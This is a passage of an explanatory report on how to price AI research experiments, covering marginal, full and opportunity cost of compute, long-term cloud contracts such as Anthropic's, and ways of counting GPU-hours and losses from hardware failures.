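# Marginal cost and full cost of compute in AI research: how to price an experiment

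## What a cost figure for an AI experiment can include

AI research proceeds largely by experiment. A team trains a model (a program that learns its behaviour from data), changes one thing about the model or the data, trains it again and compares the results. Each run takes time on specialised computer chips, and people in the field call this machine time "compute". The compute cost of an experiment is the money spent on that time, and the figure depends heavily on which expenses the person calculating it includes.

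Suppose a team runs an experiment that uses 10,000 GPU-hours on its own machines. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the most common kind of AI chip, and a GPU-hour is one chip occupied for one hour, so the experiment could occupy 1,000 chips for ten hours or eight chips for 52 days. The team could defend three figures for the cost. The electricity costs about $1,200. The full cost, which adds a share of the machines and the building, is about $14,900 if the team's cluster (its group of linked machines) is always in use. If jobs occupy the cluster only half the time, the full cost is about $28,500, because it then includes the cost of a share of the idle hours. The report explains later how these figures are calculated.

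### What the money buys

Chips are the largest single cost. They sit in computers called servers, which typically hold four to eight chips each. The servers need a fast network because a large training run splits its work across many machines. The equipment also needs a building, a cooling system and a connection to the electricity grid, which may need its own substation. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a campus that draws 200 megawatts (MW) at $8.2 billion, made up of $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for additional power infrastructure.

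Other estimates are similar, though their totals are hard to compare because they measure power differently. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research institute Epoch AI, puts a typical site at $44 billion per gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW), with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land and construction labour. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs $41 billion per GW. But Epoch AI divides by the power of the servers, while Van Nieuwerburgh divides by the power of the whole site, including cooling. Divided by the power available to its computing equipment alone, Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs about $49 billion per GW. The equipment makes up about two-thirds of the total in both estimates. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper on the economics of data centres, reports that Bank of America puts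 this share at about 80%.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of owning and running an AI data centre. In Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW site, the total is $8.5 million per MW each year, including servers, network, building, substation, energy, maintenance, labour, land and tax. The model's inputs are a power price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71% average use of the site's power capacity, and a 14% overhead for cooling and losses. These imply an electricity bill of about $0.6 million per MW each year, or about 7% of the total. The investment firm New Street Research, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, makes more pessimistic assumptions about power prices and still estimates that yearly depreciation on chips and servers is about seven times the electricity bill.

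The electricity in a cost figure depends on which equipment it covers. Epoch AI separates the power that the chips draw from the power of the servers around them, of all the computing equipment, and of the whole facility. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the usual measure of a facility's overhead, is the ratio of its total power to the power of its computing equipment. *A Survey of End-to-End Modeling for Distributed DNN Training* (2025) gives a PUE as low as 1.1 for some very large data centres and a global average of 1.56 for 2024, so the same computation can need about 40% more electricity in an average data centre than in one with a PUE of 1.1. A cost figure can also include the cost of supplying the power. *Power grids can't keep pace with AI data center boom* (Huang, 2026) cites supply-chain companies as saying that most analysts' cost models count the electricity a data centre consumes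 but leave out generation, transmission and grid infrastructure.

A cost figure can also include staff. Epoch AI's model covers the wages of data centre technicians and guards, but the researchers who design the experiments cost far more. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the whole development cost of four large models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, counting shares in the company as pay. Compute figures almost always omit researchers' pay, which is reasonable as long as nobody presents those figures as the cost of the research.

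### The vocabulary of cost

A family car can illustrate the several names that accountants and economists have for parts of this spending. Suppose the car cost $24,000, loses $3,000 in value each year, takes $1,000 a year to insure and burns 12 cents of fuel a mile. The family drives it 10,000 miles a year.

The $24,000 is a capital cost, money spent up front on something that lasts. Insurance and fuel are operating costs, which recur. For a data centre, the capital cost is much larger than a year's operating cost. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a 1 GW site on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to operate. A system's total cost of ownership is the sum of both kinds of cost over its lifetime.

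Another way to divide the same costs is into fixed and variable. A Macmillan economics textbook defines a fixed cost as one that stays the same however much the firm produces, even if it produces nothing. Car insurance is fixed, since the family owes it even if the car never leaves the driveway, while fuel is variable. Insurance is an operating cost as well as a fixed one, and so are a data centre's security guards and property tax. Adding up operating costs therefore overstates the cost of one more experiment, because the total includes these fixed costs.

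Marginal cost is the extra spending that one more unit causes. For a 100-mile trip in a car the family already owns, that is $12 of fuel. For one more experiment on machines already in place, it is mostly electricity. Average cost is total cost divided by quantity. If the family drives 10,000 miles a year, with $4,000 of depreciation and insurance and $1,200 of fuel, the average cost is 52 cents a mile. The full cost of the trip is its marginal cost plus its share of the fixed costs, or $52. If the family drives only 5,000 miles a year, the same $4,000 is spread over half as many miles, and the full cost of the trip rises to $92. The three answers for the 10,000 GPU-hour experiment differ for the same reason.

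The average cost equals the full cost here because every mile is the same. A trip towing a caravan burns more fuel, so its full cost is above the average. Experiments also vary in this way, since a run that keeps its chips busy draws more power than one whose chips spend much of the time waiting for data, even if both use the same number of GPU-hours.

Depreciation is the value a thing loses as it ages and better versions appear. For the car, it is $3,000 a year. Chips lose value mainly because better chips appear. Cottier and colleagues assume that year-old hardware is worth about 72% of its purchase price, because newer chips do more computation per dollar. A run's amortised cost is the share of the hardware's purchase price assigned to that run. For the 100-mile trip, the equivalent share of the car's price is $30.

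A sunk cost is money that no present decision can recover. If the family could sell the two-year-old car today for $18,000, then $6,000 of the price is sunk and the rest is not. A college text, CCCOnline's *Sunk Costs and Alternative Measures of Cost*, advises ignoring sunk costs when deciding what to do next, because nothing can change them. Macmillan's textbook calls the failure to ignore them the sunk cost fallacy. Fixed costs are often but not always sunk. If a lab could resell its servers, only the part of their price that it couldn't recover is sunk.

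Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. If a neighbour would pay $60 to borrow the car on the day of the trip, taking the trip costs the family that $60, even though they get no bill. On a cluster, the alternative might be running another team's experiment or selling the time to a customer. This cost can be large. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100 MW data centre in the United States one year late costs its owner more than $500 million over the site's life, partly because the owner sells its GPU-hours later.

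### Which hours, and at what price

A compute cost figure is the number of GPU-hours counted multiplied by the price of a GPU-hour. The person who produces the figure chooses which GPU-hours to count and, independently, which price to use.

The narrowest count of hours covers only the final training run, the one that produced the released model or the published result. The widest covers development compute, which includes the tests, failures and discarded versions that came before. Cottier and colleagues put development compute at 1.2 to 4 times the final run, a range based on a handful of documented projects. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for less than a quarter of company-wide research compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

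Suppose the 10,000 GPU-hour experiment was the last in a series that used 40,000 GPU-hours in total. Applying the three prices from the opening example (12 cents, $1.49 and $2.85 an hour) to either the final experiment or the whole series gives six defensible figures for the cost of the same research.

| Hours counted | Electricity only | Full cost, cluster always in use | Full cost, cluster in use half the time |
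|---|---|---|---|
| Final run (10,000) | $1,200 | $14,900 | $28,500 |
| All runs (40,000) | $4,800 | $59,600 | $114,000 |

A team that reports $4,800 has counted every run, including failed attempts, but only the electricity they used. A team that reports $28,500 for the same project has included the building and idle machines but left out three-quarters of the work. A reader who sees only the dollar amount can't tell what was left out. Counting all the work at full cost gives $114,000, which is 95 times the $1,200 figure for electricity alone on a quarter of the work.

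A published label doesn't always show which costs a figure includes. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025) has the short description "The cost of developing the AI system", but according to its notes, the figures cover only the final training run, and total development costs are typically higher.

### The price bases in use

The lowest estimates of the cost of a GPU-hour count only electricity. People tend to use them for hardware that is already paid for, such as a student's graphics card at home or a cluster that a lab's university bought. The electricity cost is then close to the marginal cost, provided the experiment displaces no other work.

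Outsiders usually estimate what a company spent by adding amortised hardware cost to energy cost. Epoch AI's researchers prefer this method, and Our World in Data republishes their numbers. Cottier and colleagues found that chips made up 44% of such a figure on average, the rest of the server 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) uses a simpler version and arrives at $0.78 an hour for one GPU, of which $0.64 is depreciation and the rest power and maintenance, assuming the chip works every hour of a three-year life. Both methods give less than full cost, because Cottier and colleagues leave out the building and the data centre's staff, and *Beyond Benchmarks* doesn't account for the time real chips stand idle.

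A rental price is what a cloud provider charges for a GPU-hour. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that it has to cover the provider's electricity, security, software and, above all, investment in equipment and buildings. Teams that rent GPUs quote this price because it is what they pay. Others use it as an estimate because the large providers publish hourly prices, although big customers negotiate private contracts at prices that outsiders often can't see. Stanford's AI Index used rental prices in 2024, and so did the Chinese lab DeepSeek, whose $5.576 million training cost, quoted in Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025*, assumes $2 per GPU-hour. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices gave figures about twice as large, on average, as amortised hardware plus energy. Businesses deciding whether to buy chips and rent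 them out compare rental prices with the cost of ownership. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis sells them a spreadsheet for this, the *AI Cloud TCO Model*, which sets rental prices beside an owner's hourly cost for servers, electricity, data-centre space and finance.

A list price is what a customer pays an AI company for a model's output, usually per million tokens. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. Researchers who test someone else's model over the internet tend to report this price, since it is the only one they see. The price doesn't show how many GPU-hours the answers took or how much of the charge is the seller's profit.

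Acquisition cost is the whole purchase price of the hardware, with nothing deducted for its later use. Company announcements and studies of the industry's scale tend to use it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects a hardware cost of $200 billion for the leading machine of 2030. Acquisition cost is the right measure of how much money a newcomer would need to compete, but it greatly overstates the cost of a single run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the final training run cost about $40 million in amortised hardware and energy, since OpenAI could keep using the machines afterwards.

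## Choosing between marginal cost and full cost

The right cost figure for an experiment depends on the decision it will be used for, and should include only the costs that the decision changes. If a team has idle machines tonight, running the 10,000 GPU-hour experiment from the opening example adds only electricity costs, about $1,200. A university with no machines can't use that figure to judge whether it could afford the same experiment, because it would also have to buy or rent the chips.

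| Decision | Cost that fits | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Run one more job tonight | Marginal cost | Extra electricity, plus the value of displaced work if other jobs are waiting |
| Give a full cluster to one of two jobs | Opportunity cost | The value of the job that has to wait, compared per GPU-hour |
| Buy or expand a cluster | Full cost of the new machines | Purchase price, finance, building and power, spread over the hours the machines will work |
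| Judge whether another group could repeat the work | That group's own cost | Electricity if it has idle machines, the rental price if it has none |
| Judge whether method A is cheaper than method B | The same kind of cost for both, usually full cost | GPU-hours at one price, plus data and anything else the methods require |

### One more job tonight

The case for marginal cost is that the lab has already paid for its machines, so running an experiment adds only the cost of electricity. Suppose an experiment costs $1,200 in electricity and its result would be worth $5,000 to the lab. Running it leaves the lab $3,800 better off. If the lab rejected it because its full cost is $14,900, the lab would not save the other $13,700, and it would lose the machine time, since unused GPU-hours can't be stored. Even $1,200 is slightly too high, because idle chips also draw some power.

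This argument only works if the machines would otherwise stand idle. Suppose the lab has 1,000 chips, so the experiment occupies all of them for ten hours. On Sunday night nobody else wants the machines, and the experiment costs $1,200. On Monday night a customer offers $2 per GPU-hour for the same ten hours. If the lab runs the experiment instead, it gives up $20,000 in revenue.

The electricity bill on Monday is about the same either way, since the chips run all night for either the lab or the customer. The marginal cost of the experiment is therefore the $20,000 that the customer would have paid. Adding the experiment's $1,200 of electricity to the $18,800 that the lab would have kept after paying for the customer's power gives the same number. Adding $1,200 to the full $20,000 would count the electricity twice.

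The marginal cost of the same job on the same machines is about 17 times as high on Monday as on Sunday, and Monday's figure exceeds the full cost of $14,900. On a busy cluster, marginal cost can therefore be higher than full cost, although people often treat it as the low estimate.

The displaced work is usually another team's experiment, which has no price. The cost of displacing it depends on whether the lab loses the work or only delays it. If the queue clears by the weekend, the other team gets its result a few days late, and the cost is whatever those days were worth. If the queue never clears, some job never runs. A lab that runs its most valuable jobs first loses the least valuable job that would otherwise have fitted. A lab that runs jobs in order of arrival delays every job behind the new one, including some that may be much more valuable.

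A lab can still estimate a range for the marginal cost without knowing what the other team's experiment is worth. If the lab could run the displaced experiment on rented machines, the marginal cost is at most the rental bill plus the cost of moving the data and code. If the lab could sell the hours, the marginal cost is at least what a buyer would have paid. If renting costs $2.50 per GPU-hour and a buyer would pay $2, the marginal cost of the 10,000 GPU-hour experiment is between about $20,000 and $25,000.

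When two jobs compete for a full cluster, the machines cost the same whichever job runs, and the electricity costs nearly the same, so the lab should compare the value each job produces per GPU-hour. Suppose job A needs 10,000 GPU-hours for a result worth $30,000, and job B needs 5,000 for a result worth $20,000. Job A's result is worth more, but job B produces $4 per GPU-hour and job A only $3. The lab should run job B first if it has other good work for the remaining 5,000 hours. If these are the only two candidates and there is time for only one, it should run job A.

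### How cheap jobs lead to new machines

Economists distinguish the short run, in which a firm can't change its capacity, from the long run, in which it can. The $1,200 figure is a short-run marginal cost. Long-run marginal cost is the extra spending that one more unit causes once the firm has had time to buy machines or give them up.

The difference between marginal and full cost matters when teams run cheap jobs regularly. A cluster of 1,000 chips offers 168,000 GPU-hours a week. Suppose existing work takes half of them, and a team starts running a 10,000 GPU-hour experiment every week in the spare time, at a marginal cost of $1,200 a week. Seven other teams do the same. Each experiment was cheap when it began, but together the eight take 80,000 of the 84,000 spare hours each week, which leaves too few for a ninth.

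The lab can refuse the ninth team, let the queue grow or buy more chips. If it buys chips, it needs about 60 more, running around the clock, for each additional weekly experiment. At the prices in the opening example, a chip's fixed cost is about $1.37 per available hour, whether or not it is used. The new chips add about $13,700 a week, and electricity brings the total to $14,900. The long-run marginal cost of the weekly experiment equals its full cost on a cluster that is always in use.

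All nine weekly experiments contribute equally to the need for new chips, because the ninth would have fitted if any of the other eight had stopped. A single experiment during a quiet week is different, because the lab doesn't plan its capacity around it. The practical test for using full cost is whether the lab would count the work when it forecasts how many machines it needs.

Large companies do consider their own research needs when they buy chips. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that roughly half of one quarter's capital spending went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. Her reasons included demand from cloud customers and "accelerating R&D by our product teams" (Computer Weekly, *Microsoft CEO speaks of global cloud factory as Azure stalls*).

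A lab deciding whether to expand should compare the full cost of the new chips with the value of the jobs they would let it run. If the queue never clears, the new chips will run every hour and cost $1.49 an hour, so a customer who pays $2 an hour every night justifies the purchase. If jobs queue only half the time, the cost rises to $2.85 per hour used, which is more than that customer pays.

With the same numbers, a lab can charge marginal cost and still pay for its machines. Suppose jobs queue half the time, and the lab charges its teams $2.85 per GPU-hour when they do and 12 cents, the cost of electricity, when machines are free. Teams that can wait use the cheaper hours, so teams with urgent work pay for the machines. If the low price fills the quiet hours, the lab collects an average of $1.49 per GPU-hour, which is what a busy cluster costs.

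### The sunk-cost objection

For a single experiment on idle machines, full costing commits the sunk cost fallacy, because it charges the experiment for chips that the lab has already bought.

A cost is sunk only for decisions that come after it. The chips a lab bought last year are a sunk cost when it decides whether to run an experiment tonight. But a research programme that runs for several years will also need chips the lab hasn't bought yet, and its funder can still shrink the programme, move it to rented machines or end it before the lab orders them. For that decision, the cost of the new machines is as avoidable as the cost of electricity.

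Over a year, the weekly experiment costs about $62,000 if only electricity is counted and about $775,000 at full cost. A manager who approves it 52 times at $1,200 makes the right decision each night, as long as the cluster has room. But the manager doesn't consider whether the whole programme is worth $775,000 until the cluster is full and the teams depend on their weekly runs.

Some of last year's spending may not be sunk even tonight, because the lab may be able to rent its machines out. SpaceX rents out computing capacity on a huge scale. According to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*, the company told investors it had enough capacity for its own models and its obligations to outside customers. When a company has customers like these, using a chip for its own research means giving up the rent.

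The objection is also weak when the person using the figure is outside the lab. The chips may be a sunk cost for the lab, but a reader who wants to do similar work has not bought any.

### Repeating the work and comparing methods

Whether another group could afford to repeat an experiment depends on the hardware that group already has. A group with idle chips of the right kind would pay $1,200 for electricity, while a group that rents at $2.50 an hour would pay $25,000. The number of chips needed at once also matters. A group with one eight-chip server can run the experiment only if the model fits on eight chips. If the experiment needs hundreds of linked chips, the group has to find a cluster before the hourly price matters.

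If two methods use only the same kind of chip, any hourly price ranks them the same way, and the ratio of their GPU-hours is the ratio of their costs. The choice of price matters when one method replaces some GPU time with something else. Suppose method A uses 10,000 GPU-hours, while method B uses 4,000 GPU-hours and $5,000 of human-labelled data. If a GPU-hour is priced at the electricity it uses, 12 cents, method A costs $1,200 and method B costs $5,480. At the full cost on a busy cluster, $1.49, method A costs $14,900 and method B about $11,000. Method B is cheaper when a GPU-hour costs more than about 83 cents.

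A lab with idle machines should choose method A for tonight's work. But if a research paper claims that method A is cheaper in general, the claim must also hold for readers whose machines are full or who have none. Full cost is the safer basis for such a claim, and readers can check the claim against their own prices if the paper reports GPU-hours and other spending separately.

### Contracts that fix the cost in advance

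Many AI companies get much of their machine time through contracts that last for years. These contracts can fix costs as firmly as buying the machines would. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published details of its contracts in its *Form S-1* (2026), dated 26 October, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company had by then promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing and owed much of this regardless of how much it used.

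Anthropic's largest cloud contracts set a minimum that it must spend. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimums from an amended filing of 2 November: $121.3 billion with Google up to July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon up to April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft up to mid-2033. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic owes these minimums "regardless of actual usage" and generally has to pay Google or Amazon any shortfall. It can leave a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, although it can also drop Microsoft capacity that never arrives.

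Anthropic has also signed leases for chips and data centres. A further amendment on 10 November put all its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026.

Some of these obligations are firmer than others. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, Amended* that about $213.8 billion of the total, which then stood at $895.4 billion, depends on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, or comes with a right to terminate. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, for up to $120.5 billion, are also easier to leave. Zinner reports that they will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, but that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January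 and March 2027. Whether spending counts as sunk therefore depends on how far off the research is and how much notice the contract requires. The SpaceXAI spending is as fixed as the Google minimum for a decision about next week's experiments, but Anthropic can still avoid most of it when deciding on research a year from now.

Someone has to pay for the chips before a lab can use them, and the lab's contract passes that cost on to it. According to Epoch AI, lenders provided roughly $35 billion to buy systems for Anthropic built on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and about $15.2 billion to build data centres. The lenders rely on Anthropic's promise of long-term payments, with conditional support from Broadcom and Google. Anthropic's payments therefore have to cover the capital cost of machines and buildings that other companies own.

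### The price of an experiment before and after signing

Suppose a lab is negotiating a contract for machine time at $2 per GPU-hour, with electricity included, and expects to run a 10,000 GPU-hour experiment. If it dropped the experiment, it could sign for 10,000 fewer hours, so before signing the experiment costs $20,000, all of it avoidable. Once the lab has signed, the same experiment can have several costs.

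| Situation | Extra cost of the experiment |
|---|---|
| Before signing, when the lab can still contract for fewer hours | $20,000 |
| After signing, if the hours would go unused | $0 |
| After signing, if all hours are in use and the lab can buy more at short notice for $3 each | $30,000 |
| After signing, if all hours are in use, no more are for sale and customers would pay $3.44 for each | $34,400 |

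The marginal cost of zero is lower than the $1,200 on an idle cluster that the lab owns, because here the supplier pays for the power. Some contracts leave a small marginal cost. For example, some of Anthropic's power and data-centre agreements pass fuel costs on to the company without a cap, so it would pay for the fuel burned for an extra experiment (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

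For the marginal cost to be zero, the lab must also be on track to spend less than its contract's minimum. If it would exceed the minimum anyway, each extra hour adds $2 to its bill. A lab in the first year of a seven-year contract may not know which is true, because an hour that looks free now may count toward a minimum that the lab would have reached later.

Anthropic's situation in 2026 was closer to the bottom of the table than to the zero. Global Data Center Hub quotes the company as saying that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" in which customers want more than it can supply. Its experiments can therefore compete with customers for machines. *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (Axios, 2026) describes the Amazon deal as providing capacity to both train and run Claude.

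In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic would hardly have agreed to the higher price unless it expected the extra compute to be worth it. An internal budget that charged experiments the multi-year price would therefore have understated what they cost the company in that quarter.

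Revenue gives a rougher estimate of the value of the displaced work. Compute and infrastructure took 58 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute, or $3.44 an hour at the assumed compute price of $2, as shown in the table. The value of an hour taken from customers could be higher, because Anthropic spends part of its compute on research that earns nothing yet. It could also be lower, because the next customer may pay less than the average.

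Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic secures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. A research team that asks for more machines in December 2026 therefore can't increase supply until about the end of 2027. Until then, the company has to take machine hours from other work or pay the short-notice price.

The shortage is partly deliberate. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described planning capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of the company's forecasts, so that it could meet its obligations if demand was weak. A company that contracts for only the compute it would need in a poor year will be short of machines in most other years. Its experiments will usually carry an opportunity cost, even though it owes most of the money for the machines whether or not it runs them.

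If demand collapsed, the cost of an extra experiment would fall towards zero, but the average cost of each GPU-hour used would rise. A lab that contracts for a million GPU-hours at $2 each and uses half of them pays $4 for each hour it uses. A researcher deciding whether to run another experiment on the idle hours should use the near-zero cost, and an investor asking what the lab's research costs should use the $4.

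### When the machines set the schedule

A lab that owns its machines gets the lowest price per GPU-hour by keeping every chip busy. The simplest way is to make each training run just large enough to fill the cluster until the next one is ready. The hourly price then looks excellent, but how quickly the lab gets results depends on the size of the cluster.

Suppose a lab wants to train a model that needs 3.36 million GPU-hours. On 1,000 chips of its own, at $1.49 an hour, the run costs about $5.0 million and takes 20 weeks. If the lab rents 5,000 chips at $2.50 an hour, the run costs $8.4 million and takes four weeks. Using its own cluster saves $3.4 million, but the result arrives 16 weeks later. A competitor may release a better model in that time, so the delay, which neither cost figure includes, could easily cost the lab more than it saves.

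When a large run ends before the next is ready, the lab has idle chips and may launch experiments that it would never have rented machines for. These experiments add little compute cost if they use only idle hours, but researchers still have to set them up and read the results, and their time is expensive.

Labs can't easily avoid idle chips by changing the size of the cluster between runs. A team may find a fault after a run and need to repeat part of it, and a lab that sells its chips may not be able to buy new ones when it next needs them. Using the chips to serve customers also takes time to pay off, because demand doesn't jump when training ends, and it varies during the day. A planner who prices next year's research as if every chip will always be busy will almost certainly set the budget too low.

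## Counting the hours: used, allocated and paid for

People use "the GPU-hours of the experiment" to mean the hours used, the hours allocated or the hours paid for. The 10,000 GPU-hours in the running example are the hours allocated to the experiment. Some of them may have produced nothing, for instance while the job restarted after a crash. They also leave out the hours the lab pays for when no job holds the chips.

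Productive hours are the hours of computation used in the result. Allocated hours are the hours for which the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, reserved chips for the experiment. Paid hours are the allocated hours plus the experiment's share of the time the owner's machines were idle.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to count one run's chip-hours in several ways. The company trained its language model Beam on 6,144 chips over 21.9 days, and 77.0% of that time went into training steps that the final model kept. For 1.7 of those days, the cluster did other work. The run used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack, and the company kept the other eight as spares.

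| What the count covers | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Training steps that the final model kept | 2.49 million |
| The whole run, without the 1.7 days of other work | 2.98 million |
| All 21.9 days on 6,144 chips | 3.23 million |
| All 21.9 days on every chip in the same racks | 3.63 million |

The largest count is 46% higher than the smallest. The best figure for Beam's allocated hours is 2.98 million, because the two larger counts include other people's low-priority jobs, which the company ran on the spare chips. None of the four counts includes time when the machines sat idle before or after the run.

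### How to measure each count

The training program's log records when each step began and ended. Productive hours are the total time of these steps, minus the time spent on steps the team later discarded. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a study of Google's TPUs, counts time as productive only if the progress reached a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which training can resume.

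Allocated hours come from the scheduler's log and equal the number of chips multiplied by the time between the job's start and end. This count is the easiest to get and hard to get wrong, but it doesn't show whether the chips were doing anything. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) matched scheduler records with readings taken every second from 756 chips at a university. In jobs that lasted at least two hours, the chips were active for 61% of the time. For another 24%, the job had not loaded a program onto the chip, in some cases because it was still downloading a model. For the remaining 15%, a program was loaded but did almost nothing.

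Power readings can reveal this idle time, but they are a poor way to count hours. Lei and colleagues measured one chip at about 110 watts with an inactive program loaded and about 35 watts with none, so idle hours use some electricity but much less than busy ones. Over the month, the cluster's chips used 41.6% of the energy they would have used at their rated power. Dividing that energy by the rated power to estimate hours would have missed more than half of them. Power readings also don't show whether the team kept the work or lost it in a crash.

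Paid hours are the number of chips the owner bought or contracted, taken from the cluster's accounts, multiplied by the hours in the period. The accounts don't show which experiment used which hours, so somebody has to choose a rule for dividing the empty hours among experiments.

### Where the hours go

Large training runs lose time to hardware failures because the chips work in step, so one failed chip stops the rest. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours.

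After a failure, the chips sit idle while software detects the fault, restarts the job and loads the last checkpoint. Then they repeat the work done since that checkpoint. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured both losses on a cluster that trained a model on 480 chips. Across 23 crashes, the cluster lost an average of 0.98 hours of work and spent an average of 33 minutes loading, so each crash wasted about 730 GPU-hours on average. Beam's run restarted 103 times. Training typically resumed within ten minutes but took about 50 minutes to get back to 95% of its usual speed, and in 19 cases it crashed again before reaching that speed.

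Teams can reduce the repeated work by saving more often, but saving takes time too. If saving takes *s* hours, the team saves every *T* hours, and a crash happens every *M* hours on average, the share of time lost is roughly *s/T + T/2M*. The second term reflects that a crash destroys half an interval's work on average. The loss is smallest when *T* = √(2*sM*). At Lablup, saving took 18 seconds and crashes came every 56.2 hours, so the best interval was about 45 minutes. For most of the training, the team saved every 133.5 minutes and lost 2.2% of the time. With the best interval, it would have lost about 1.3%.

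Spare machines let a run restart without waiting for a repair. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers as spares. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) reports that the best cloud providers hold back 2% to 6% of their servers. The owner pays for the spare servers' hours, but they don't appear in the scheduler's record of the run.

Jobs also hold chips before they start working, and some never start. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, examined 40 million records from Alibaba and found that in 52.7% of them the job received its chips but never became ready to run. This is a share of records, not hours, and the share of hours would be much smaller if these jobs released their chips quickly.

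Debugging sessions can waste a larger share of their reserved time. Researchers often work in notebooks, interactive documents where they write a few lines of code, run them and look at the result. The notebook may hold its chips all day while the researcher reads and types. *NotebookOS* (Carver, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that in notebook sessions at the software company Adobe in 2021, reserved chips were idle more than 81% of the time, and nearly 70% of them did no work during their session. On a Princeton cluster where most work ran as queued jobs, *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) found that jobs that never used their chips took only 2.8% of the reserved time.

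Finally, there are gaps between jobs. When an experiment needs 1,000 chips, the scheduler may have to keep some empty until smaller jobs finish on the others. Setting up a new cluster can also take weeks, and Nanos and colleagues allow for a month of paid tuning at some large cloud providers. These gaps can be small on a well-run cluster. Lablup's training jobs, for example, occupied its cluster about 96.6% of the time.

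### Goodput, and a model of what failures cost

Goodput is the share of paid time that yields useful work. Nanos and colleagues, who work at SemiAnalysis, published formulas for the time that failures take away from it. For a job that restarts from a checkpoint on a spare machine, the loss from each failure is:

*lost GPU-hours = (detection time + half the checkpoint interval + restart time) × chips in the job + repair time × chips the failure takes out*

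Multiplying the hours lost per failure by the number of failures in a month gives the monthly loss, and multiplying that by the hourly price gives its cost. The whole job is idle during detection and restart. During repair, only the broken equipment is idle if a spare is ready; otherwise the whole job is.

SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator* applies this to a cluster of 5,184 chips, with 4,096 of them in one training run. With a highly rated provider, a failure occurs every 4.8 hours and downtime takes up 12.90% of the paid hours, compared with every 2.9 hours and 27.73% with a lower-rated provider. Idle spares add 0.62% in both cases.

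The higher figure follows, for example, if detecting a failure takes 15 minutes, checkpoints are an hour apart, restarting takes 15 minutes and repairing 64 chips takes an hour. Each failure then loses 4,096 + 64 = 4,160 GPU-hours, so 249 failures a month lose 1.04 million of the 3.73 million hours paid for. If no spare were ready, the same inputs would give a loss of about 55%.

These percentages refer to the whole cluster, including about 1,100 chips outside the run that lose almost no time. The run itself loses about 16% of its time with the better provider and 35% with the worse one.

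This is an industry model, and its results depend on inputs that SemiAnalysis chose from its own tests and interviews with customers. The firm also rates cloud providers and sells research on GPU prices. In the article, the same cluster loses 6%, 11% or 21%, depending on the provider and the software used to recover from failures. The modeled loss also depends heavily on job size, and falls below 1% for every provider when jobs of 64 chips run on a cluster of 2,048.

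The model's failure rates are somewhat pessimistic. SemiAnalysis assumes one failure per 25,000 GPU-hours for good providers and one per 15,000 for worse ones, while the measured runs had about one per 27,000 for Lablup, 29,000 for Beam and 51,000 for Llama 3. Beam's run lost about 17% of its allocated hours, close to the model's 16%, while Llama 3 lost less than 10%. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance lost only 3% over three months on 9,600 chips. A 35% loss would be worse than any of these.

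Goodput can also improve as engineers gain experience with a cluster. Over the final fifth of Beam's training steps, it rose from 73.2% to 92.3% after engineers had adjusted the alerts, the checkpoint interval and the detection of faulty hardware. A short experiment on a new cluster may therefore lose a much larger share of its time than a later run on the same machines.

### A busy chip can still be slow

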